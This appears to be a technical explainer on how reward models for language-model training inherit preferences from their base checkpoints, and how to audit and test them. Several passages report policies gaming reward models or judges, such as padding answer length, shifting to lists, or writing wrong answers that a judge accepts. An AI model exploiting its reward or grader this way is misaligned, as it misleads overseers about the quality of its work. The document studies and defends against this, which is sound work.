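Across all ten models, the choice of base model by itself explained 27 percent of the variation in how much their rankings differed, but position on the RewardBench leaderboard explained much more. With both in the same regression, leaderboard position had a coefficient of 0.69 and base model only 0.05. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and ranked near the top of the leaderboard, while none of the six Llama-based models had more than 8 billion, so this sample can't cleanly separate the effect of base model from the effects of size and overall quality.

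The team also found that common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. After they controlled for whether a word is positive or negative, the effect was still significant in eight of the ten models for the question about the worst thing ever, and in five for the question about the greatest. Pretraining leads a language model to give common words a higher probability, and the team suspects that some of this preference carries over into the reward scores.

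### Agency and communion

A ranking of 100,000 tokens is hard to interpret, so the follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), grouped words by meaning. Its main word list came from a dictionary that psychologists had built to measure two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals (such as "freedom", "success" and "ability"), and communion covers relationships (such as "love", "family" and "friendship"). The dictionary contains stems, such as "achiev", and the team wrote out the endings by hand because an automatic search would have counted "winter" as a form of "win".

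They tested the same ten reward models on 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. For each version, they scored 263 agency and communion words instead of the whole vocabulary. That takes about 14,000 scores per model in total, roughly one-eighteenth of the number needed for a single exhaustive search with Gemma.

When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences had a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups) of 0.40 to 0.43. If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a d of 0.4 means a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61 percent of the time. The paper calls this a medium effect, although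 the usual benchmark for "medium" is 0.5.

The Llama-based models' preference for agency is also only relative to the Gemma-based models. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, and the Llama-based models ranked communion words higher than the Gemma-based ones did. A reward model could score a word highly just because the word was common in its training text, but that would raise the word's rank for both questions. The reversal therefore suggests that the models differ in how they evaluate these words.

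Results from a second word list, which covers five moral themes, were less clear. On the question about the best thing, Llama-based models favored words about authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favored words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the question about the worst thing. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity went in the same direction on both questions, so they may reflect familiarity with the words more than values.

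### Tracing the difference to the language models

If the reward models inherited these preferences, the language models they started from should show them too. Christian and colleagues checked the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. The chat versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal when the prompt asks for the worst thing. The pretrained versions did too, so the difference was there before any chat or preference training.

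To find the largest differences between two language models without relying on a word list, the team used the log-ratio of their probabilities, which can serve as a reward. The raw ratio gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they multiplied it by the token's average probability. If p is the probability of a token under Gemma and q its probability under Llama, the score is

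½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Suppose a piece of code has p = 10⁻¹² and q = 10⁻⁹. Its log-ratio is 6.9, but its weighted score is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A word with p = 0.1 and q = 0.5 has a smaller log-ratio, 1.6, but a much larger weighted score, 0.48.

To test the measure, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". The weighted score put all ten at the top of the list.

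In a comparison of the ordinary chat versions of Llama and Gemma, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 tokens, meaning Llama favored it most relative to Gemma. "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion. The gap mostly grew with model size. Part of that growth could come from larger models putting more of their probability on a single answer, which the weighting would count as a larger difference.

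These probabilities come from the output layer, which an ordinary reward model lacks. The preference must therefore also be present in the hidden states, though the study doesn't identify where.

### Training two lineages on the same data

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical settings. Each run used the Bradley–Terry loss, LoRA, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and two passes through the data in batches of 16. The preference pairs came from either Skywork or Unified Feedback. The team saved each model every 1,000 steps and ran an exhaustive token search on each saved version.

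In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first saved version. It narrowed over the first four, then leveled off and remained until training ended at step 9,578. The two models moved toward each other on the words whose ranks changed most. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy".

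A gap that levels off within a run could still shrink with new data. At 16 pairs per step, the first pass through the Skywork pairs ended around step 4,800, so for most of the flat stretch the models were training on pairs they had already seen. The runs with different amounts of data are more informative.

| Reward models compared | Preference pairs | Agency–communion gap after training |
|---|---|---|
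| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 from Unified Feedback | Present |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 from Skywork | Present |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 from Unified Feedback | Largely gone |
| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 from Unified Feedback | Present |
| Llama and Gemma, public models trained with a regularizer | More than 630,000 from several collections | Large |

The source of the pairs made little difference, but about 100,000 pairs were enough to remove most of the gap between Llama and Gemma. The larger datasets also involved more training steps, about 13,000 for 106,000 pairs compared with 1,600 for 13,000 pairs, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more varied data from that of longer training.

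The figure of 100,000 isn't a general threshold either. A reward model started from Qwen2.5 3B Instruct favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one did. Its gap with the Llama-based model didn't narrow during the Skywork run and may have widened. A team that chooses a Qwen checkpoint for its benchmark scores could end up with a reward model that has this preference.

The public models in the last row are the Generalizable Reward Models of Yang and colleagues. Christian and colleagues suggest that the text loss used to train these models, which preserves features learned in pretraining, could also preserve unwanted preferences. But the models also differ from the team's own in data and training, so a fair test would require training both lineages on the same pairs, with and without the text loss.

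### How far the results extend

Relying on one-word answers is probably the most serious limitation. Preference datasets consist mainly of full replies, so a reward model learns little from them about how to score "Freedom" by itself. The score then depends heavily on features from the starting checkpoint, and the gap could be much smaller for ordinary answers.

Christian and colleagues (2025) also searched for longer answers with very high or low scores by repeatedly swapping tokens to change the score. They found some of the same patterns as with single tokens. However, many of the highest-scoring answers were ungrammatical and full of emoji, and the searches for two- and three-token answers used only one reward model, which was based on Gemma. So these results can't show whether Llama- and Gemma-based reward models would disagree about two well-written paragraphs.

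The controlled runs trained only small models, and they used LoRA. Full fine-tuning might remove the gap with fewer pairs. The difference also appears in public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, which suggests that it isn't limited to small models, but the training of those models wasn't controlled. Using the same learning rate for every checkpoint may also have favored one of them. Agency and communion are only two of many values on which lineages could differ, so closing the gap on those two doesn't show that the data has overridden everything else the reward model inherited.

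The results for each combination of checkpoint and data also come from one finished model, so some of the differences could be due to the random seed.

### Differences that come from the random seed

An earlier study, *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), measured how much the seed can matter. The team pretrained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five versions at each size had the same architecture and drew on the same collection of text, but used different seeds, which changed the initial weights and the sample of text each one saw. The team then tuned each version five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

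The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. At the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time. Reward models that started from the same checkpoint also scored each other's choices higher than the other reward models did. Agreement between reward models that share a starting checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that an answer is good.

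This suggests combining reward models whose errors differ. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five and averaged their scores, after adding a small penalty to the loss that kept the scores of each pair centered near zero. Without it, each reward model could have used a different zero point for each prompt. In best-of-N sampling on the Reddit summaries, the chosen answer beat the supervised policy's own answer this often, according to a larger reward model:

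| Reward model, 3 billion parameters | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five models with different tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The larger reward model had been trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it may have shared some of their errors. A chat model that hadn't seen the data also rated the ensembles above single models. In its ratings, using different pretraining seeds gave a significant advantage on summaries, but not on the helpfulness task.

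Even those ensembles shared errors. When the team trained a policy for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50 percent, although only about 8 percent of the preferred and rejected answers in the data were lists. Policies trained on summary preferences doubled the length of their summaries, and those trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. All five reward models in an ensemble rewarded these changes, so averaging their scores couldn't prevent them.

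Later work has mostly looked for ensembles that need less compute. According to the review in *UMM-RM* (2025), ensembles of LoRA-tuned models resist reward hacking better than a single shared network with several score heads, and averaging the weights of several reward models improves reliability on unfamiliar inputs. These methods usually start from one pretrained checkpoint, so every member inherits the same preferences from it. Weight averaging can't combine Llama with Gemma because their networks have different shapes.

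The seed experiments alter what a model happens to learn from the same source, while the Llama–Gemma comparison can also alter the source. Averaging many seeds would reduce the random differences but leave Gemma's preference for communion in place. In concurrent work cited by Christian and colleagues, Murthy and colleagues tracked value trade-offs in language models during RLHF. They found that differences between base models were largest at the start and narrowed but did not disappear.

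### The claim that every language model contains a reward

If pretraining leaves preferences in a checkpoint, a developer might be able to use them directly, without preference data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Generalist Reward Models* that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a usable reward model. They call its output the endogenous reward.

The argument relies on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain someone's behavior. The assumption is that the people who wrote the training text chose each token with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the token's reward plus the value of what follows, and α controls how random the choices are. A language model uses the same formula to compute probabilities from its logits, the raw outputs of its last layer. Fitting Q to the text is then the same problem as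 training the language model, so the logits can stand in for Q.

Subtracting the value of the next position from Q gives a reward for each token. Over a complete answer, the intermediate values cancel and leave

r(x, y) = α log π(y | x) + V(x)

where V(x) depends only on the prompt. The endogenous reward therefore ranks answers by how likely the language model is to write them. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) had already derived a similar reward from a model's logits, using the average log-probability per token.

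Using Qwen2.5 7B Instruct with no reward-model training, the method scored 70.2 percent on RM-Bench. The best trained reward model in the comparison, Skywork's version of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 70.1 percent. Asking the same Qwen model whether each answer was good gave a score of 64.6 percent. The reward also depends on the prompt. On preferences from academic work, accuracy was 76.9 percent when the prompt described an academic assistant and 30.4 percent when it described one for entertainment.

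But the method's advantage over the Skywork model came entirely from the chat category, where it led by 15.2 points. It did slightly worse on math, code and safety. The paper's category scores for the method average 71.5, not the overall 70.2 it reports, and this discrepancy is larger than the method's overall lead.

Qwen2.5 7B Instruct is also a poor test of the claim, because its developers had already trained it on preferences. A high score from this checkpoint doesn't show that next-token prediction was enough. The base version would have been a better test.

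The score used in the experiments also differs from the one in the proof, because Li and colleagues gave later tokens less weight. On RM-Bench, each token counted 93 percent as much as the one before, until the weight reached a minimum of 3 percent of the first token's at about the fiftieth token. An error near the end of a long calculation would therefore hardly affect the score.

When tokens have unequal weights, the intermediate values no longer cancel. Adding the same number to every logit at one position leaves the language model's probabilities unchanged, so next-token training doesn't determine that number. The number doesn't affect rankings when all tokens have equal weight, but it can when later tokens have less. The tested score therefore depends partly on a number that the theory leaves arbitrary.

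Without the weights, a long answer can rank below a short one even when each of its tokens is much more likely. A 20-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 has a log-probability of −13.9, while a 200-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a log-probability of −21.1.

The theory also has gaps. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) describes the same kind of inverse reinforcement learning as next-token training plus a term that ties each token's value to the value of the next position. This inverse reinforcement learning matches ordinary training exactly only when that term is left out.

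Li and colleagues prove that the endogenous reward's preferences can't differ from the true ones by more than αHε/2, where H is the answer's length in tokens and ε is the largest error in the log-probability of any token. With α = 1, 200 tokens and an error of 0.01, the limit is 1, the largest difference possible, so it guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes that the writers' choices followed the true reward. But people who write online often repeat popular mistakes, and a language model trained on their text will give those mistakes a high probability.

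Probability was also a poor measure of quality in OpenAI's summarization work, where it ranked summaries from trained policies no better than chance.

In policy training, the endogenous reward raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five math benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. The paper doesn't compare this with training on an uninformative reward, which matters because Fan and colleagues got most of their improvement from a reward model with an untrained score head. In the paper's example, the original model wrote Python code and got stuck, while the trained one gave a clean solution. Some of the gain may therefore come from tidier answers instead of better judgment. In theory, repeating the process also wouldn't produce a further gain, because the new policy is already optimal for its own reward.

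The authors acknowledge that the method could reinforce a model's biases. If a team used it with Llama and Gemma, the models' preferences for "Freedom" and "Love" would enter the reward directly, with no human labels to reduce the difference between them.

A weaker version of the claim has more support. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) reports that the hidden states of general language models contain information about whether a response is correct, but extracting it required training a classifier. *L3Ms* (2024) uses a language model's average log-probability as the initial reward and then tunes it on human preferences. This uses what the checkpoint already contains while still allowing the preference labels to correct it.

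### How to run an audit

A team can adapt the Llama–Gemma experiment to check its own reward model. Before training, it can compare the probabilities that the candidate checkpoints give to contrasting groups of words. This takes little compute, because one pass through a language model gives the probability of every possible next token. The comparison also shows which preferences to examine more closely.

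1. Choose two starting checkpoints from different lineages, with similar sizes and the same kind of chat training. Train reward models from both on the same preference pairs, with a separate search for the best learning rate, and repeat each run with at least three seeds.
2. Write probe prompts in opposite versions, such as the best and the worst thing. Include full answers as well as single words. For example, if a user asks whether to accept a promotion abroad, one answer could emphasize the career opportunity and another the ties to family, with the same facts and about the same length.
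3. Rank the probe answers within each reward model, because raw scores from different models aren't comparable.
4. Repeat the training with several amounts of data, such as 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 pairs and then the full dataset, and see whether the gap between lineages shrinks.

For single words, one number can summarize the preference. Let D be the median rank of the communion words minus the median rank of the agency words, where rank 1 is the highest. A positive D means that the reward model favors agency. Subtracting D for the worst thing from D for the best thing, then halving the result, removes any fixed tendency to score certain words highly:

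S = (D_best − D_worst) / 2

Here is an invented example with 100 words.

| Reward model | Best thing: agency, communion | D_best | Worst thing: agency, communion | D_worst | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From lineage A | 40, 60 | 20 | 55, 45 | −10 | 15 |
| From lineage B | 58, 42 | −16 | 47, 53 | 6 | −11 |

The two lineages are 26 ranks apart, but whether that is a large gap depends on how much S varies between seeds. If each lineage's value is an average over three seeds and S has a standard deviation of 8 within each lineage, the gap has a standard error of about 6.5 and would be hard to explain by chance.

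The pattern across data sizes helps to identify the cause.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The lineages differ, and the gap shrinks with more pairs | The preference comes from the checkpoints, and the data is correcting it |
| The lineages differ, and the gap stays the same | The preference comes from the checkpoints, and the data contains little that bears on it |
| Seeds differ as much as lineages do | The difference is mostly random |
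| The lineages agree with each other but not with people | The preference comes from the data or from pretraining that both lineages share |

In the last case, the team can keep the checkpoints and change the preference data. If the preference remains, shared pretraining is the more likely source. The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues found a possible example when it compared the ten reward models' rankings with those from a website where volunteers choose between pairs of topics. The volunteers ranked "Black people" around 200th of some 7,500 items, while the reward models ranked it around 6,600th on average. The researchers suspect that training against harmful answers taught the models to avoid the subject altogether. Comparing Llama with Gemma would not have revealed this if both ranked the term equally low.

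An audit therefore needs human judgments as well as a second lineage. A few hundred probe pairs labeled by the people the reward model is meant to represent would show which lineage is closer to their preferences and whether both are wrong.

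## Testing the starting checkpoint in policy training

In policy training, the reward model scores answers that the policy generates, rather than answers the developer chooses as in an audit, and the policy keeps shifting toward whatever scores highest. A reward model with high accuracy on held-out pairs can still train a poor policy if its few errors are ones the policy can find.

Suppose a reward model overrates answers with one bad habit by 0.5 points and is otherwise correct. If only 1 percent of the test answers have the habit, the model's accuracy barely drops. But with a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the optimal policy's odds of showing the habit are e^(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000, times the starting policy's odds. A policy that starts with the habit in 1 percent of its answers would end with it in 99.6 percent. A policy that starts with it in one answer in 100 million would end at about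 0.02 percent, and in practice would probably never produce it during training. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the example shows why the same reward error can ruin one policy and leave another unharmed.

Best-of-N sampling optimizes against the reward model much less strongly than PPO does. With 16 samples, the first policy would give an answer with the habit at most 15 percent of the time. A reward model can therefore be good enough for best-of-N and still fail in PPO.

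### RewardBench 2's downstream experiments

The best-of-16 test that gave the 0.87 correlation with RewardBench 2 used answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT. Malik and colleagues found that the Factuality domain predicted the results best. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, since none of the best-of-16 tasks directly tests those skills. The team also tried generating answers with stronger chat models, but so many of the answers were correct that choosing among them revealed little about the reward models.

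The PPO runs used 17 of the paper's own reward models. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, used prompts from the Tulu preference mixture and set β to 0.05. The PPO column gives each policy's average score on nine tasks.

| Reward model starts from | Preference pairs | Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 6 | 49.8–60.0 | 48.0–53.6 | 59.5–60.7 |
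| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 1 | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | Tulu and Skywork | 2 | 64.8, 68.7 | 51.7, 52.4 | 59.9, 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 2 | 65.6, 66.7 | 49.2, 50.0 | 58.5, 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 1 | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 2 | 71.9, 72.9 | 55.7, 56.4 | 55.8, 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

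The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. The three reward models from Llama Instruct have the highest benchmark scores and best-of-16 results, but they improved the policy least, apart from the three models deliberately trained on flipped labels. Without the flipped-label models, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.66 between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 results, and about −0.72 between RewardBench 2 and PPO results.

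Among the nine reward models in the first three rows, the benchmark score made almost no difference to how well the policy scored after PPO. A reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, slightly better than the 59.8 from a reward model that scored 68.7. But Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint from each setting, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still score well in this table.

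*Nemotron-Cascade* also reports that a higher RewardBench score doesn't always produce a better policy. Nvidia trained the same 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the largest gave the best Arena-Hard results. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers, a weakness that pair accuracy didn't reveal.

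### Separating the checkpoint from the data

Some of the PPO runs differ only in the reward model's starting checkpoint. With the Tulu pairs, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and one epoch, policies trained with two reward models from Tulu SFT scored 59.5 and 60.3. A policy trained with a reward model from Llama Instruct scored 56.4, which is 3.5 points below their average. With both preference mixtures and the same settings, the gap is about 5.3 points. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. Relative to that score, policies trained with the Llama-based reward models gained about 40 percent as much as those trained with the Tulu-based ones in the first comparison and 17 percent as much in the second.

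These differences are larger than the 0.8 and 1.3 points between pairs of policies from repeated settings. The gap also persisted when the team lowered β to 0.0325. But the comparison involves only six reward models.

The effect of the preference data seems smaller. A reward model trained from Tulu SFT with the same settings, but only on Skywork pairs, produced a policy that scored 58.5, 1.4 points below the average with Tulu pairs. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and the PPO prompts. However, the Skywork mixture is also less than a third the size of the Tulu mixture and, unlike the Tulu mixture, has no answers from the policy itself. Training on 80,000 pairs from the Tulu mixture would help separate the effect of size from that of content. Combining the two mixtures did no harm, so the problem was probably something missing from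 the Skywork data.

Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should come from the policy's lineage, but their experiment tests a narrower claim, since Llama Instruct and Tulu SFT share all their pretraining and differ only in chat training. *Llama 2*'s argument about mismatched knowledge therefore doesn't easily explain the result. The experiment also doesn't show how a Qwen or Gemma reward model would perform, because the team only used reward models with the policy's tokenizer.

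One possible cause is that reward models favor the style of their starting model. In a separate test with 977 prompts and answers from eight models, reward models ranked answers from their own starting model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did, even when all were trained on the same preference data. A reward model trained from Llama Instruct might therefore push a Tulu policy toward Llama's style without making its answers better. The PPO critic, discussed below, is another possible cause.

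The team recommends applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a checkpoint that suits the policy, instead of using that reward model itself.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly may give the policy little to learn from. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to the variance of the scores on the policy's own answers. For a prompt x, the reward variance is

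Var(r) = ½ × average of ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )²

where y and y′ are two independent samples from the policy. Policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, make an answer more likely in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, the updates are tiny.

In this invented example, the policy gives answer A or B and almost never C. The correct order is A, B, C.

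| | Probability | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 50% | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Answer B | 50% | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| Answer C | Almost 0 | −1.00 | 0.30 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | | 0.0004 | 0.16 |
| Probability of A after one step of size 1 | | 50.5% | 59.9% |

The second reward model ranks C above B, but the policy never writes C, so the mistake has no effect. Most of the first model's reward range separates C from the others. The first model would be the safer choice in best-of-N sampling, since a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best sample, however narrow the margin.

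Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training uses gradients estimated from a few samples.

Multiplying every score by a constant greater than 1 raises the variance without making the reward model more informative. Razin and colleagues therefore divide each reward model's scores by their standard deviation across 5,000 answers, ten for each of 500 prompts. The total variance is then 1, and V is the share that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences in average score between prompts, which don't help the policy choose an answer.

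To test the theory, they trained five reward models from one supervised version of Pythia 2.8B, varying how many of the preference pairs came from the policy. Another reward model, ArmoRM, labeled the pairs and served as the true reward. They also made a perfectly accurate but uninformative version of ArmoRM by multiplying its scores by 0.001 on half the prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
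|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunken reward improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell.

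After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on other models' answers correlated at −0.51. In a repeat with Pythia 1B, the correlation for variance was only 0.41, but an average of variance and accuracy reached 0.89. When the policy's supervised training used the reward model's dataset, even the average reached only 0.29. Variance is therefore useful for spotting a reward model that will train the policy too slowly, but it is not enough by itself to rank good candidates.

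All five learned reward models started from the same checkpoint, so the differences came from their data. If a team's preferred checkpoint gives low variance, the team can try adding pairs from its own policy before rejecting the checkpoint.

### The best reward model changes with the policy

Razin and colleagues then trained six policies with each of four public reward models, again using ArmoRM as the true reward. They used RLOO, a policy-gradient method similar to GRPO. The table shows the average gain in true reward over three runs. "GRM" stands for Generalizable Reward Model, from Yang and colleagues.

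| Policy | GRM, Gemma 2 2B | GRM, Llama 3.2 3B | Tulu 2 on Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, supervised | 0.176 | 0.148 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia 2.8B, supervised | 0.140 | 0.167 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, supervised | 0.280 | 0.278 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, supervised | 0.248 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
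| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.096 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

A Llama-based reward model did best with each of the four Llama policies, but also with Pythia 2.8B. The Llama-based reward models were larger than the Gemma-based ones, and the four reward models differ in training data, so these results are only weak evidence for choosing a reward model from the same family as the policy. Several differences between reward models, including all those in the last row, are within the variation between runs.

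The Gemma 2B reward model had the highest variance with every policy, and its own score increased the most. It was also the least accurate on the policies' answers, so a large part of that increase didn't carry over to the true reward.

The training algorithm also affected the results. When the team switched the supervised Llama 3.2 1B policy to GRPO, the Tulu 2 reward model lost its lead, and all four gains were between 0.274 and 0.290.

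### The risk of shared blind spots

A reward model from the policy's own family may share the policy's errors, as in the earlier example of the false claim about a medicine. Most of the recent tests closest to this question use generative judges, so their results may not fully apply to reward models with a score head.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school math using judges from several families. The next table covers the 0.5-billion-parameter policy. AUC, measured before training, is the probability that the judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The last column gives the later rise in the judge's acceptance of wrong answers, as a share of the largest possible rise.

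| Judge | AUC before training | Rise in wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 |

The policy fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge from its own family least, but that judge was also the most accurate. The other three judges started with similar accuracy, and the policy fooled the Qwen judge more than one of the two from other families and less than the other. Sharing a family with the policy therefore had no consistent effect here, although the judges also differed in size. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, more accurate judges tended to be harder to fool (rank correlation −0.69).

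A judge from another family can also accept the same bad answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Gemma 3 12B served as both policy and judge, and in three of five runs the policy learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. When a Qwen judge graded answers from the affected runs, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 35 percent to 62 and 64 percent. That share was 1 percent or less when the Qwen judge had to solve each problem before seeing the policy's answer.

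Judges from different laboratories share some blind spots. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know." Judges from four laboratories, at strict settings, rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. On one dataset, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88 percent of the time. Llama policies trained with these judges refused to name 89 to 98 percent of the former capitals they had known. Training with a majority vote of five judges caused nearly the same loss.

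A reward model may also favor the style of its own model family. *CHARM* (2025) reports that reward models systematically overrate certain policies compared with human preferences, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) warns that a policy can receive inflated rewards when it shares a base model with the reward model and the reward model favors that base model's style. This is dangerous if the bonus grows as the family's habits become more pronounced, because the policy can then increase its reward by exaggerating them. An equal bonus for every answer would do little harm, because policy training compares the policy's answers with one another.

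None of these experiments separates the benefit of a familiar reward model from the cost of shared errors. A better test would use two policies and two reward models, one of each from lineages A and B, with the same preference data and similar accuracy. If G_AB is the true gain when policy A trains with reward model B, the average effect of matching is

( G_AA + G_BB − G_AB − G_BA ) / 2

This cancels any general advantage of one policy or one reward model. A positive result would mean that the benefits of matching outweigh the drawbacks. To measure the drawbacks separately, people would also have to check the highest-scoring answers for errors that only the matched reward model missed.

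### Starting the critic and averaging reward models

PPO's value function, or critic, can start from the reward model or from the supervised policy. Starting from the reward model gives the critic features for judging answers, but the reward model was trained only on finished answers. Starting from the supervised policy gives the critic features that capture the policy's style, but it needs a new output head.

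In 2023, Zheng, Dou and colleagues compared the two starting points for the critic in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* and found that they converged to similar results. Training the critic for a while before updating the policy made the early stage more stable. These results came from one set-up and may not apply when the reward model and policy have different chat training. If Malik and colleagues started each critic from the reward model, as is common, their Llama-based runs changed both the reward model and the critic. Repeating those runs with a critic from Tulu SFT would show how much of the drop in performance came from the rewards. RLOO and GRPO have no critic, so this choice doesn't arise.

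Weight averaging is a way to use several starting checkpoints without running several reward models. WARM (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of separately trained reward models into one network. One version starts these models from different points along the same supervised training run. On summarization, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4 percent of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model.

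The reward models that WARM averages must share their pretraining, because matching positions in independently pretrained networks don't represent the same features, even when the networks have the same shape. WARM therefore can't remove errors that come from the shared base checkpoint. Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles can reduce some of these errors because their members were pretrained with different seeds.

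### A test plan in order of cost

The tests that need the least compute can eliminate weak candidates before the team starts policy training. The first three steps can use the same prompts and policy samples, but the PPO run needs a separate set of prompts for evaluation.

1. Measure pair accuracy on the usual held-out pairs and on pairs sampled from the intended policy. People or automatic tests should label the second set, for which 500 pairs is a reasonable size. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the reward model with the highest accuracy on other models' answers among the five had the lowest on the policy's own, so the second set should count for more.

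2. Measure reward variance with ten policy answers to each of 500 prompts. Divide the scores by their overall standard deviation, then average the variance within each prompt. This takes 5,000 scores per candidate and no new labels. A low value is a warning, especially if most prompts have almost no variation. A high value is useful only if accuracy on the policy's answers is also good.

3. Run best-of-N with 1, 4, 16 and 64 samples, and have an independent grader check the chosen answers. If the reward model's score keeps rising while the independent grade falls, larger searches are finding its errors. Automatic tests or human checks are the best graders where available. If the grader is a language model, it should come from another family and solve the problem before reading the answer. A different family isn't essential for every task, since *BAITBENCH* (2026) found no clear leniency toward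 a judge's own family when Claude and GPT models looked for cheating by AI agents. Best-of-N shouldn't decide the winner by itself, because it would have favored the Llama-based reward models that did worst in RewardBench 2's normal PPO runs.

4. Run a short PPO trial with the two or three best candidates. Keep the policy, prompts and critic start the same, put the reward scores on a common scale so that β has a comparable effect, and compare policies at similar KL divergence as well as after the same number of steps.

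In the PPO trial, the team can track reward hacking with the method from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which grades the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. A constant gap between the judges' scores may only mean that one judge is more generous, but a widening gap suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge. The team should also track answer length and results by question type, since Yue and Vance found that overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the loss of nearly an entire category.

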